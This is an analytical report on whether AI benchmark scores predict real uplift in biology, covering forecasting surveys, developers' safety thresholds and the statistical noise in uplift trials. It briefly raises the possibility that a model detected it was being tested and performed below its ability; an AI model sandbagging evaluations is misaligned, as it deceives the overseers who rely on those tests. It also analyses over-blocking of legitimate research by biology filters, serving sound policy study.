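The last premise is the strongest. Checking a test's predictive validity requires separate results for several models, but the 2025 trial gave participants a mixture of models and reported one combined result. That single data point is not enough to show how outcomes change with benchmark scores.

Anthropic has tested successive models in trials that score the laboratory protocols people produce. Anterola and colleagues compare the results with the models' approximate scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% on the test and raised protocol scores by a factor of 1.82, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 38% and raised them by a factor of 1.97. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest test score, about 42%, but Anthropic judged it slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and it made more critical errors.

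This looks like direct evidence that scores can rise while usefulness falls, but the reversal may be noise because the trials were small and reported without confidence intervals. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability. Three models are too few to tell these explanations apart. The trials also assessed written protocols rather than completed experiments.

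The lack of data is more serious for misuse than for research. A laboratory can record how many experiments its staff finish with each new AI model. Anterola and colleagues point out that researchers have no similar way to check a model of biological attacks, because sophisticated modern attacks have essentially never happened. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack, but nobody can compare those estimates with real outcomes.

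### Three conclusions of different strength

People who say that biology thresholds are unpredictable could mean any of three things:

- With present data, nobody can calculate from scores the level of ability at which AI becomes useful.
- People can predict that level, but only within a wide range.
- No amount of data would make prediction possible.

The premises support the claim about present data, mainly because tests miss important steps and few studies pair scores with results. The uneven rise in success makes both problems worse, since small errors in the estimates for each step become a large error in the total. A developer who sees a model gain 10 points on a virology test currently has no sound way to estimate how many more people would finish an experiment as a result.

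Some forecasts are still better than others. Poor performance on a necessary step sets an upper limit on success. The results of the 2025 trial make a gain of more than 20 percentage points very unlikely for the novices and models it tested. In the computer security example, the average number of completed steps gave some warning before the first complete run. A forecaster who knows the task, the user and the weakest step can therefore often rule out both very low and very high estimates. The five premises allow this kind of forecast, and several of the calculations above depend on it being possible. The width of the range should be based on the record of past forecasts.

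The claim that prediction is impossible in principle needs a further premise, such as that the link between benchmark scores and practical results changes unpredictably with every new model, and no one has shown this. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* gives the claim some support, saying that scientists are largely unable to predict the outcomes of even "simple" biological questions. But forecasting how often people succeed does not require forecasting each experiment. An insurer with records of past fires can estimate how many houses will burn down in a year without knowing which ones. Biologists could build similar records for common laboratory tasks by repeating trials with successive AI models. No such records exist for catastrophic misuse, so forecasters will probably have to use ordinary laboratory work as a proxy, without being able to check how well it represents misuse.

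## How forecasts of scores and of usefulness turned out

Few forecasts about AI and biology have come due, so there is little record of how accurate they tend to be. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, has run two surveys whose forecasts can now be compared with results. In one, the typical respondent expected AI models to take years longer than they did to outperform a top team of virologists on a written test. In the other, respondents predicted how many beginners would finish the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial, with and without AI, and the typical respondent expected AI to help far more than it did.

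### When models would match the best virologists

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. One question was when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The median answer was after 2030.

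The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) polled the experts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME newsletter that Wish Pittsburgh reposted. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that in April 2025, FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could already match a group of top virologists. The median respondent had expected this to take more than five years, but it happened within a few months.

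The exact date depends on what counts as passing. The question was about outperforming the top team, and FRI says only that o3 matched it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says the models of early 2026, which scored 55% to 61%, were on a par with teams of top virologists, so the teams may have scored higher than o3's 43.8%. Even if models reached the teams' level only in 2026, the median forecast was at least four years too late.

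Part of the respondents' error was misjudging models that already existed. A model that could outscore the typical virologist on SecureBio's test had been available since February 2024, but the scores weren't made public until April 2025, so most respondents probably had to guess how well current models would do.

TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* gives the missing scores, reporting that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 26.9% in its June 2024 version to 33.6% in its October version. At that rate, a model would have reached 43.8% about six months later, in April 2025. Two scores are a poor basis for a trend, and the close match is partly luck, but someone who had seen the scores would have had good reason to answer earlier than 2030.

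### How many beginners would finish

In the other survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main result. The table shows their median forecasts and what happened.

| | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
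| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The differences in the table are gaps between medians, which may not match the gap a typical respondent had in mind.

The forecast for people with AI was clearly too high. If their true completion rate had been 27%, the chance that four or fewer of the 77 would finish would have been less than one in a million. At the 16% superforecasters predicted, it would still have been below 1 in 200. The forecast for the internet group was less clearly too high, because at a true rate of 12%, five or fewer of the 76 would finish about 9% of the time.

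Whether respondents overestimated the benefit of AI depends on the measure. An increase from 12% to 27% is a gain of 15 percentage points and a risk ratio of 2.25. The trial's results make a gain of that size very unlikely, but they are still compatible with a risk ratio of 2.25.

Virologists' forecasts of the completion rates were the least accurate, but their medians imply a risk ratio of only 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks by pooling the trial's results. The virologists mainly overestimated beginners, and may have done so because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was to learn. Their forecast for the AI group was 35 points too high, and 23 of those points came from overestimating how well people would do with only the internet. The same error accounted for about 1 point of the superforecasters' 11-point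 overestimate.

The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, although Parry and colleagues consider it robust. None of the differences they tested was statistically significant. The closest was between virologists and everyone else on the AI group's success rate (40% against 20%, p = 0.065). When the researchers resampled their respondents at random, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples.

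Some further evidence suggests that virologists did worse. Parry and colleagues scored respondents on 12 questions about the trial, and the 15 most accurate were 10 superforecasters and 5 biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of finding no virologists among the 15 would be about 1.5%. However, the researchers describe the cutoff as arbitrary, and a different one might have included some virologists.

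*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament on AI, pandemics and other risks.

### Whether one mistake explains both errors

A single belief could produce both errors. Someone who thinks a virology test measures practical laboratory ability will expect a long wait before models pass it, because practical ability seems far beyond a chatbot. Once models pass, the same person will conclude that the models have practical ability and can give beginners much of what an expert could.

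Experts in the survey about test scores treated the VCT as an important sign. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if a model matched the top team on it. Once the scores were public, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argued that available models can help anyone who works with viruses overcome practical problems.

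Superforecasters reacted less to the same hypothetical score, raising their median estimate of the risk from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to *AI and Biological Risk*. They also made the most accurate forecasts of the trial. This fits the idea that overrating test scores caused the overestimates, although the two surveys may have had different respondents.

In the survey about the trial, the median estimate of the risk was 0.3%, although models had matched the top team by then and the earlier experts' fivefold increase implied a risk near 1.5%. Respondents also estimated the risk if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median rose only to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory raised their estimate by less than a test score had raised the earlier experts' estimate. Superforecasters made up a larger share of respondents in this survey, which may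 explain some of the difference.

Respondents also overestimated how well the internet group would do. Overrating test scores cannot explain this, because that group worked without the model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices found the tasks considerably harder than experts and pilot tests had indicated.

A more general tendency could also explain the overestimated benefit. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed forecasts of 66 research projects with known results in *Forecasting Social Science* and found that people on average overestimate the effects of treatments. Expertise in the field did not make forecasts more accurate. If the same tendency applies to laboratory trials, people would have expected too much from AI even without seeing a benchmark.

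The number of tasks could have added to the error. If 49% of people without AI passed each of three independent tasks, about 12% would pass all three. If AI raised the pass rate for each task to 65%, about 27% would pass all three. The median forecasts were also about 12% and 27%, so a respondent could have arrived at them by expecting AI to help moderately on each task.

Similarly, people may have underestimated how fast test scores would rise because they did not know the current scores, or because they underestimated AI progress in general. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark performance has exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

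Confusing scores with usefulness could therefore plausibly have contributed to both errors, but either could have happened without it. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same people to forecast both test scores and laboratory success, then showing half of them a new model's test scores. If that half raised their forecasts of laboratory success by much more than the later results justified, the scores would be misleading them.

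### Forecasts for repeat trials

About three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 respondents answered further questions after seeing the trial's results. They predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026, and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

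The range for 2026, 6% to 7.5%, is narrow. In a group of 77, each person accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so only a result of exactly five completions would fall within it. The range shows that respondents largely agreed, but chance alone could easily move the result outside it.

A result would have to be much further from 7% to count against the forecast. If the true rate were 7%, there would be only about a 4% chance that ten or more of the 77 people would finish, and about a 2.5% chance that one or none would. Any number from two to nine would therefore fit the forecast. A number in that range could also fit the 2030 forecast of 11%, because at that rate nine or fewer people would finish about two times in three. A repeat of the same size could reveal a large error in the forecast, but it would probably not show whether the success rate had already reached the level expected for 2030.

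METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. If 6.6% still succeeded without AI, about 17 of 77 people would then finish with AI, far too many to be consistent with the forecast.

The forecast for 2026 may be too low. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% completion rate by the pooled risk ratio of 1.32 gives about 9% for models from 2025. Respondents who had been much too optimistic may have moved too close to the observed 5.2%, which depended on only four people. The respondents also made their forecasts before the analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that newer models avoid some of the errors that held participants back. No published trial has yet tested the forecast.

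### One forecast with dates

*AI and Biological Risk*, which appeared between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the end of that year, predicts when AI will be able to support people in biological misuse. It separates help with known threats from help with the research needed for new ones, and gives these median dates:

- experts, known threats: already passed
- novices, known threats: late 2025
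- experts, new threats: late 2026
- novices, new threats: early 2028

Developers' decisions in 2025 are consistent with the forecast for novices but don't prove it correct. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. These were thresholds for acting out of caution, and the developers had not shown that novices could succeed.

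The evidence from tests with novices is less favourable to the forecast. The 2025 trial found no significant gain, but it mostly used models from before the forecast was written, so it cannot show what models could do by the end of the year. *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes from Reflection's small planning exercise that neither of the two 2026 models it compared materially helps novices. The exercise gives limited support for that conclusion because it had no group working without AI and included no laboratory work.

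The late 2026 date is based on a different kind of test. The post's author extrapolated METR's estimates of how long a programming task AI can complete, and expected models to succeed half the time on eight-hour tasks by about April 2026 and more reliably by about December. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, was 12 hours, so the April date was correct or slightly too late. The author calls such measures very weak proxies for biological capabilities, and nobody appears to have measured how much the same models help experts with new biological research.

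The author also asks what "significant support" for experts means, and suggests it could mean doubling the speed of development or halving its cost. Until someone chooses a definition, people who agree on everything that happened in 2026 could still disagree about whether the forecast was right.

### What two surveys can show about predictability

The FRI questions had clearer answers, but two surveys provide very little evidence about predictability in general. Everyone in a survey predicted the same events, often from the same information, so their errors would tend to go in the same direction. Asking another 77 people about the trial would have measured opinion more precisely, but there would still have been only one trial to check their forecasts against.

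Most experts in the survey about test scores expected the capabilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040, so by 2025 their forecasts, too, could have been proven wrong only by capabilities arriving earlier. FRI reports that models have met one of the survey's 13 capability scenarios and probably a second. If some of the others take until the 2050s, the forecasts for those will have been too optimistic.

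The surveys show that a knowledgeable group's median forecast can be wrong by several years about when a score will be reached, and by more than 20 percentage points about a laboratory result. This is a good reason to use wide ranges, but the medians alone do not show how wide. Someone whose median date was 2031 may have thought 2025 quite possible or may have ruled it out.

Better information might still improve forecasts. When the survey respondents predicted the date, they had not seen the virology scores, and no large trial had measured what beginners could do unaided. Future forecasters will have both the scores and trial results. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that the average forecast was quite predictive of a treatment's actual effect, although it was too high. If people overestimate AI's benefit in the laboratory by a fairly constant factor, researchers could correct forecasts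 for it, but they would need forecasts and results from many trials to estimate that factor.

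## How AI developers decide that a threshold has been reached

Developers have to choose safeguards for each new model, although nobody can yet calculate from its scores how much it would help someone do harm. Their policies, usually called safety frameworks, describe the thresholds for action in words. Developers then run a set of tests and judge whether the model matches those descriptions.

### The wording of the thresholds

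Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework each have two levels for biological and chemical weapons. The table summarizes the wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce, which is from April 2026 for Anthropic and April 2025 for OpenAI.

| Level | Whom the model would help | What they could do | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | "Significantly help" |
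| Anthropic's CB-2 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | The same, with damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | "Significantly help" |
| OpenAI's High | "Novice" actors | Create known threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI's Critical | An expert | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | "Enable" |

A model would also reach OpenAI's Critical level if it could complete every step of producing a regulated or new biological threat without human help. "Counterfactual" assistance means help that people would not otherwise have had.

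Companies agree most about the threshold for helping beginners. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, the frameworks of six member companies in May 2025 contained slight variations on one threshold, which is reached when a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources. The frameworks all described the necessary help as "significant," "meaningful" or "material," and the Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgment about how much help that is.

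If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, developers could reasonably disagree about whether the increase is significant. The chance has doubled, but 98% of novices would still fail.

Some frameworks also include reliability in their criteria. Amazon's criterion is whether a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and Meta's is whether people could "consistently" carry out complex laboratory work. A model that helped one novice in 20 to succeed might therefore reach OpenAI's High level but not Amazon's threshold.

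Whether a model reaches a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. In 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time. The Forum points out that a baseline that moves forward over time can hide a large total change. If each of five successive models raised people's success rate by 30% over the one before, no single model would come close to doubling it, but together they would multiply it by 3.7. A fixed baseline year avoids this problem, but it becomes less relevant to deciding whether to release one more model.

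*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Low scores are unsurprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But the companies could improve considerably by copying one another, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

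### Ruling a capability out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, but had not shown that Opus 4 could do so. Ho and Berg quote its explanation that the step was "precautionary and provisional" because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. Later that year, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as High, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level.

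Both companies in effect used a rule-out standard, under which a developer adds safeguards unless the evidence shows that the model is below the threshold. Weak evidence therefore leads to more safeguards. Under a rule-in standard, the developer would add them only once the evidence showed that the model had reached the threshold.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a small planning trial that was part of the evidence about Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

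Anthropic acknowledged it was unsure how the uplift it measured translated to the real world. The institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers as of July 2025, although Ho and Berg mention one for Meta's Llama 3.

### A line at twofold uplift

Anthropic has also tried setting a numerical threshold for the protocol-writing trials. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company chose a factor of 2 in advance. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anthropic listed such a trial for Claude Opus 4.5 among its tests for ASL-4, the next level of safeguards.

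The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful, but the apparent decline lasted for only one model. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, participants averaged 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview.

An illustration shows how uncertain ratios like 1.82 and 1.97 could be. Suppose that each group has 10 people, and that individual scores have a standard deviation equal to 40% of their group's average. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then about

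√(0.4²/10 + 0.4²/10) ≈ 0.18

The 95% interval runs from the measured ratio divided by 1.42 to that ratio multiplied by 1.42, so a measured ratio of 1.97 has an interval of 1.4 to 2.8. A trial with a measured ratio of 1.97 would need about 5,400 people in each group to show that the true ratio was below 2.

With this much noise, a model with a true ratio of 1.8 would score above 2 about 28% of the time, and one with a true ratio of 2.2 would score below 2 about 30% of the time. If a developer tested five successive models that all had a true ratio of 1.8, at least one would score above 2 about 80% of the time. With a sharp threshold, a small sampling error can therefore lead to a large change in safeguards.

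When the measure is this noisy, the decision depends heavily on whether the standard is to rule out a doubling or to establish one. In the illustration, a developer could rule out a doubling only if the measured ratio was below about 1.4, and could establish one only if it was above about 2.8. Both of Anthropic's figures fall in between, so they would justify stricter safeguards under a rule-out standard but not under a rule-in standard.

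Using several kinds of evidence reduces the influence of any one noisy result. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this, but says it is still unclear which combination of evidence is enough to show that a model has reached a threshold. Tests that share a weakness can also all be wrong in the same way. For example, a model that detects when it is being tested could perform below its ability on all of them.

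Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy instead calls for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. This avoids decisions that depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2, but it also makes Anthropic's decisions harder to predict or check, because the company chooses what counts as compelling after seeing the results. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with that model's February 2026 release under ASL-3, but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for later models.

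### Judgments about CB-2 in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as having reached CB-1, so the harder decisions concerned CB-2. In April, with Claude Opus 4.7, it admitted that the wording of CB-2 was a problem. It said that many existing models already gave "significant help" to people working on new weapons, if the phrase was taken at face value. Anthropic considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the wording.

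Mythos Preview, from the same month, did well on written tests. It scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to *Section 2*, and 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's mark of 0.80. But nobody in the protocol trial produced a complete protocol with its help. In a separate trial, graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much better because of the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2.

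In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted users and Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, to everyone else. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." A reader who took the April wording literally could easily conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

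In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, described this threshold, CB-2, as "functionally replacing rare expert talent." Anthropic considers such talent the limiting factor in developing new weapons. It judged, "with some uncertainty," that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold.

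If many ordinary models already met the old wording, Anthropic could not have used it to identify which ones needed stronger safeguards. The revised version is also closer to something that experts can test. Still, a company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it may be lowering its standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that outsiders cannot easily tell improvement from weakening unless companies explain their changes. Anthropic discusses this change in a separate part of its *Risk Report*.

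Anthropic also relies on comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, starts from the finding that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, similarly argues that in biology Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic therefore treated Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

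Developers save time by comparing a new model with a similar one they have already tested thoroughly. But any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one, and small differences can add up over several releases.

The reasoning about CB-2 is close to a rule-in standard. One important weakness is enough to conclude that a model is below the threshold, but to show that it is above, a developer would have to come close to making a new weapon, which nobody could ethically do. When the evidence is uncertain, developers will therefore tend to conclude that the threshold has not been reached, even if everyone judges the evidence honestly.

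A real weakness in a model is still useful evidence, but it is less reassuring when the users are experts, who may be able to supply what the model lacks. Their ability to do so matters less under the revised wording, where the threshold depends on whether the model can stand in for rare experts. Anthropic has also added safeguards without waiting for a model to reach CB-2, so a developer can take precautions even when it has formally judged that a model is below the threshold.

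### What has changed since Epoch AI's criticism

Ho and Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed eight developers' biological tests in June 2025. They objected that many of the tests were saturated, and found that developers disclosed too little about the rest for outsiders to know what those tests measured. Some secrecy is sensible because details could help someone misuse a model, but developers also left out harmless information, such as how hard they had tried to elicit the model's abilities.

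Developers varied widely in how much they disclosed about their biological tests. Anthropic described ten for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any. Ho and Berg also pointed out that companies have an incentive to test too little, since a worrying result could lead to more restrictions on their products.

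The 2025 laboratory trial has since supplied some of the physical evidence they asked for, though only for older models. Anthropic has introduced harder computer-based tests aimed at CB-2, such as modeling and designing RNA sequences. It has also disclosed more about how it runs them. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1 could criticize the limits on one test because Anthropic had published them.

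In that test, people had up to two or three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The reviewers estimated that the tokens cost $50 and that a suitable scientist earns $150 to $250 an hour, which comes to $300 to $750 for two to three hours. The model might have done better with a larger budget. Equal spending is not obviously the right standard, but Anthropic could settle the matter by showing how the score changes as the budget grows.

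The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. They were less satisfied with the evidence, which relied heavily on expert opinion, possibly from fewer than ten people. Only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. If one expert in four would find a model's help good enough to replace a rare specialist, a panel of three would include no such expert 42% of the time, and a panel of nine about 8% of the time.

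Independent checking has improved less. Anthropic's contents lists for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 include biological red teaming with CAISI, a US government center for AI standards. In red teaming, testers try to get dangerous help from a model. SecureBio has also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. But for Mythos 5.1, the reviewers found no sign of an independent check on the chemical and biological conclusions, although outside researchers had tested the model for other risks. So Ho and Berg's complaint that outsiders must take developers' word for their results still applies to one of the least certain judgments.

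### Acting early and acting late

A developer can restrict a model before it knows that the model is dangerous, and this can be reasonable even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose that restrictions cost legitimate users an amount C, that an unrestricted dangerous model would cause harm L, and that the restrictions would prevent a share e of that harm. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it is worthwhile when

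p > C / (e × L)

If the harm would be 20 times the burden of the restrictions, and the restrictions would prevent half of it, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 10%, rather than wait until danger is more likely than not. But the harm is difficult to estimate. For a catastrophe it could be enormous, and any figure is mostly guesswork. A developer who assumes a large enough harm can justify almost any restriction, so the burden on legitimate research should also be measured.

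A filter can block many legitimate conversations for each malicious one because very few users intend harm. Suppose that one biology conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and that the filter blocks 95% of malicious conversations and 1% of legitimate ones. Only about one blocked conversation in 1,050 would then be malicious.

Anthropic changed its filters after they blocked too much legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If the burden on researchers falls by the same proportion and the filters still stop as much misuse, the probability needed to justify them in the example above falls from 10% to 1.5%. More precise safeguards therefore make it easier to justify acting early.

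Some of the research that remains blocked could be valuable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. It also argues that sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a request's scientific purpose is not enough to determine whether it is safe.

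CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports five cases in which Anthropic banned working scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. The company said it could not assert that the scientists intended harm. One of them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, was preparing a grant application for research that could make a virus more transmissible, and there were signs that the work was for a military research body. Anthropic may never learn whether such a ban prevented serious harm or stopped a vaccine project.

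Anthropic also had to revise its rules as models improved. It had set lighter rules for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because, it said, those models could not meaningfully help skilled users with dangerous biological research. It does not think the same is true of its newer models. A developer can therefore decide early that a threshold has been reached for beginners and still leave skilled users with fewer restrictions, which is one reason to assess different kinds of users separately.

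After a company decides that a threshold has been reached, it also has to apply the safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biology filters did not cover 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. This gap was probably less dangerous than a similar one in a public product, because contractors are a smaller group and the company knows more about who they are. But in the formula above, e is zero for any conversation the safeguards do not cover, whatever threshold the company has declared.

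### Shared thresholds and warning levels

Companies can reach different decisions about similar abilities because their thresholds differ. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, but in November 2025 Google DeepMind judged that the later Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Google's threshold. These decisions do not show which model was more capable, because Google's threshold depends on whether a model's help would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale," while OpenAI's depends on what the model could help a novice do.

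Anterola and colleagues argue that such differences press cautious companies to match less cautious ones. They propose a common minimum threshold, though any company could set a stricter one. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and a computer simulation would combine the estimates and their uncertainty. A model would reach the minimum if the 90th percentile of the simulated results exceeded an agreed ratio. If that ratio were 2, a model with a 10% probability of at least doubling the chance of success would reach it.

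The improvement would also have to come mainly from the stages with physical or practical barriers. Otherwise a model could reach the minimum by helping with stages that were already easy, without making a completed attack much more likely. No published estimates cover all the stages, so regulators can't apply the rule yet. A group led by the research organization FAR.AI is working on the problem for the European Union.

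Existing law does not set a common minimum standard for AI developers. California's SB-53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but not for missing a standard that other companies meet. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their commitments vague.

Another proposal would keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 but add warning levels between them. Each level would depend on a measurement, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct the model. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level, such as more outside testing at one and tighter access at the next. Partial evidence would then lead to some action, whereas today a developer can cite one missing ability and conclude that the model is below the threshold.

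Some frameworks already have steps of this kind. Microsoft's framework has a medium level, below high and critical, for models that give a trained expert some help with a known threat.

With several warning levels, crossing any one of them would have smaller consequences than crossing a single threshold. If a developer added safeguards at ratios of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, a model measured at 1.97 would already have the first set, and a result of 2.03 would add one more. The measurements would still be just as noisy, and models would cross a level by chance more often because there would be more levels to cross. The levels would also need agreed rules for moving back down, because a later, larger trial might show that an earlier warning was a false alarm.

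## What evidence could link scores to usefulness

To learn whether test scores predict usefulness, researchers need both scores and real results for each of many models. For example, they could compare each model's score on a virology test with the share of beginners who finished an experiment with its help. If that share were usually higher for models with higher scores, a new model's score would be evidence of what people could do with it.

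A trial meant to check benchmark scores also has to give each person a single model, so that each result can be matched to one model's score. In the 2025 laboratory trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues, people could use several models. This resembles ordinary use, but the results can't be cleanly matched to a single model's score.

### Predicting uplift with a formula

Vaccaro and colleagues propose learning the link by regression, a statistical method that finds the formula that best fits past results. Theirs has the form

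U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, BM₁ to BMₙ are a model's scores on n benchmarks, and each coefficient β is the change in uplift per point on one benchmark when the other scores stay the same. Researchers would estimate the coefficients from trials of older models. They could then predict the uplift of a minor new version from its scores alone, and run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a preset limit. For biology, the paper suggests combining scores on graduate-level biology exams with a measure of how reliably a model follows instructions, but it does not estimate any coefficients.

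There are too few results to estimate the coefficients in a formula that predicts usefulness from benchmark scores. A formula with five benchmarks has five unknown coefficients, and each tested model supplies one equation. With three models, researchers could usually pick any values for two of the coefficients and still find values for the other three that fit the results perfectly. A perfect fit would therefore not be evidence that the formula was right.

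The problem can arise even with two benchmarks if their scores rise together, as in this invented example.

| Model | Test A | Test B | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Second | 35% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Third | 40% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Fourth | 50% | 84% | not yet measured |

The formulas U = 0.04A and U = 0.02B both fit the first three models exactly, but for the fourth model they predict uplifts of 2.0 and 1.7. METR notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated, so testing more models may not help much unless some are good at one kind of test and bad at another.

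The formula also needs a constant. Without one, it predicts an uplift of zero for a model that scores zero on everything, meaning that nobody who used the model would succeed. People using a useless model should succeed about as often as people without it, which is a ratio of 1. The paper may have left the constant out for simplicity, but adding it to a formula with five benchmarks makes six unknowns. Researchers would then need at least six sufficiently different models, and more to find out how large the formula's errors are. Starting with one score and a constant would be more realistic, since researchers could begin to check that formula with three or four models.

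The closest thing to suitable data is a set of Anthropic results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. In protocol-writing trials, the uplift ratio was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. In a planning trial, it was 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.5 for Opus 4, so each kind of task would probably need its own coefficients. An earlier planning trial, reported in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, gave a ratio of 2.1. If that figure is for the same model, the ratio fell to 1.5 with no change in the model's benchmark scores.

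A line fitted to the results for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 against their approximate scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) would have predicted a ratio of about 2.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. Instead, Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were so small that noise could explain both the missed prediction and the trend it was based on.

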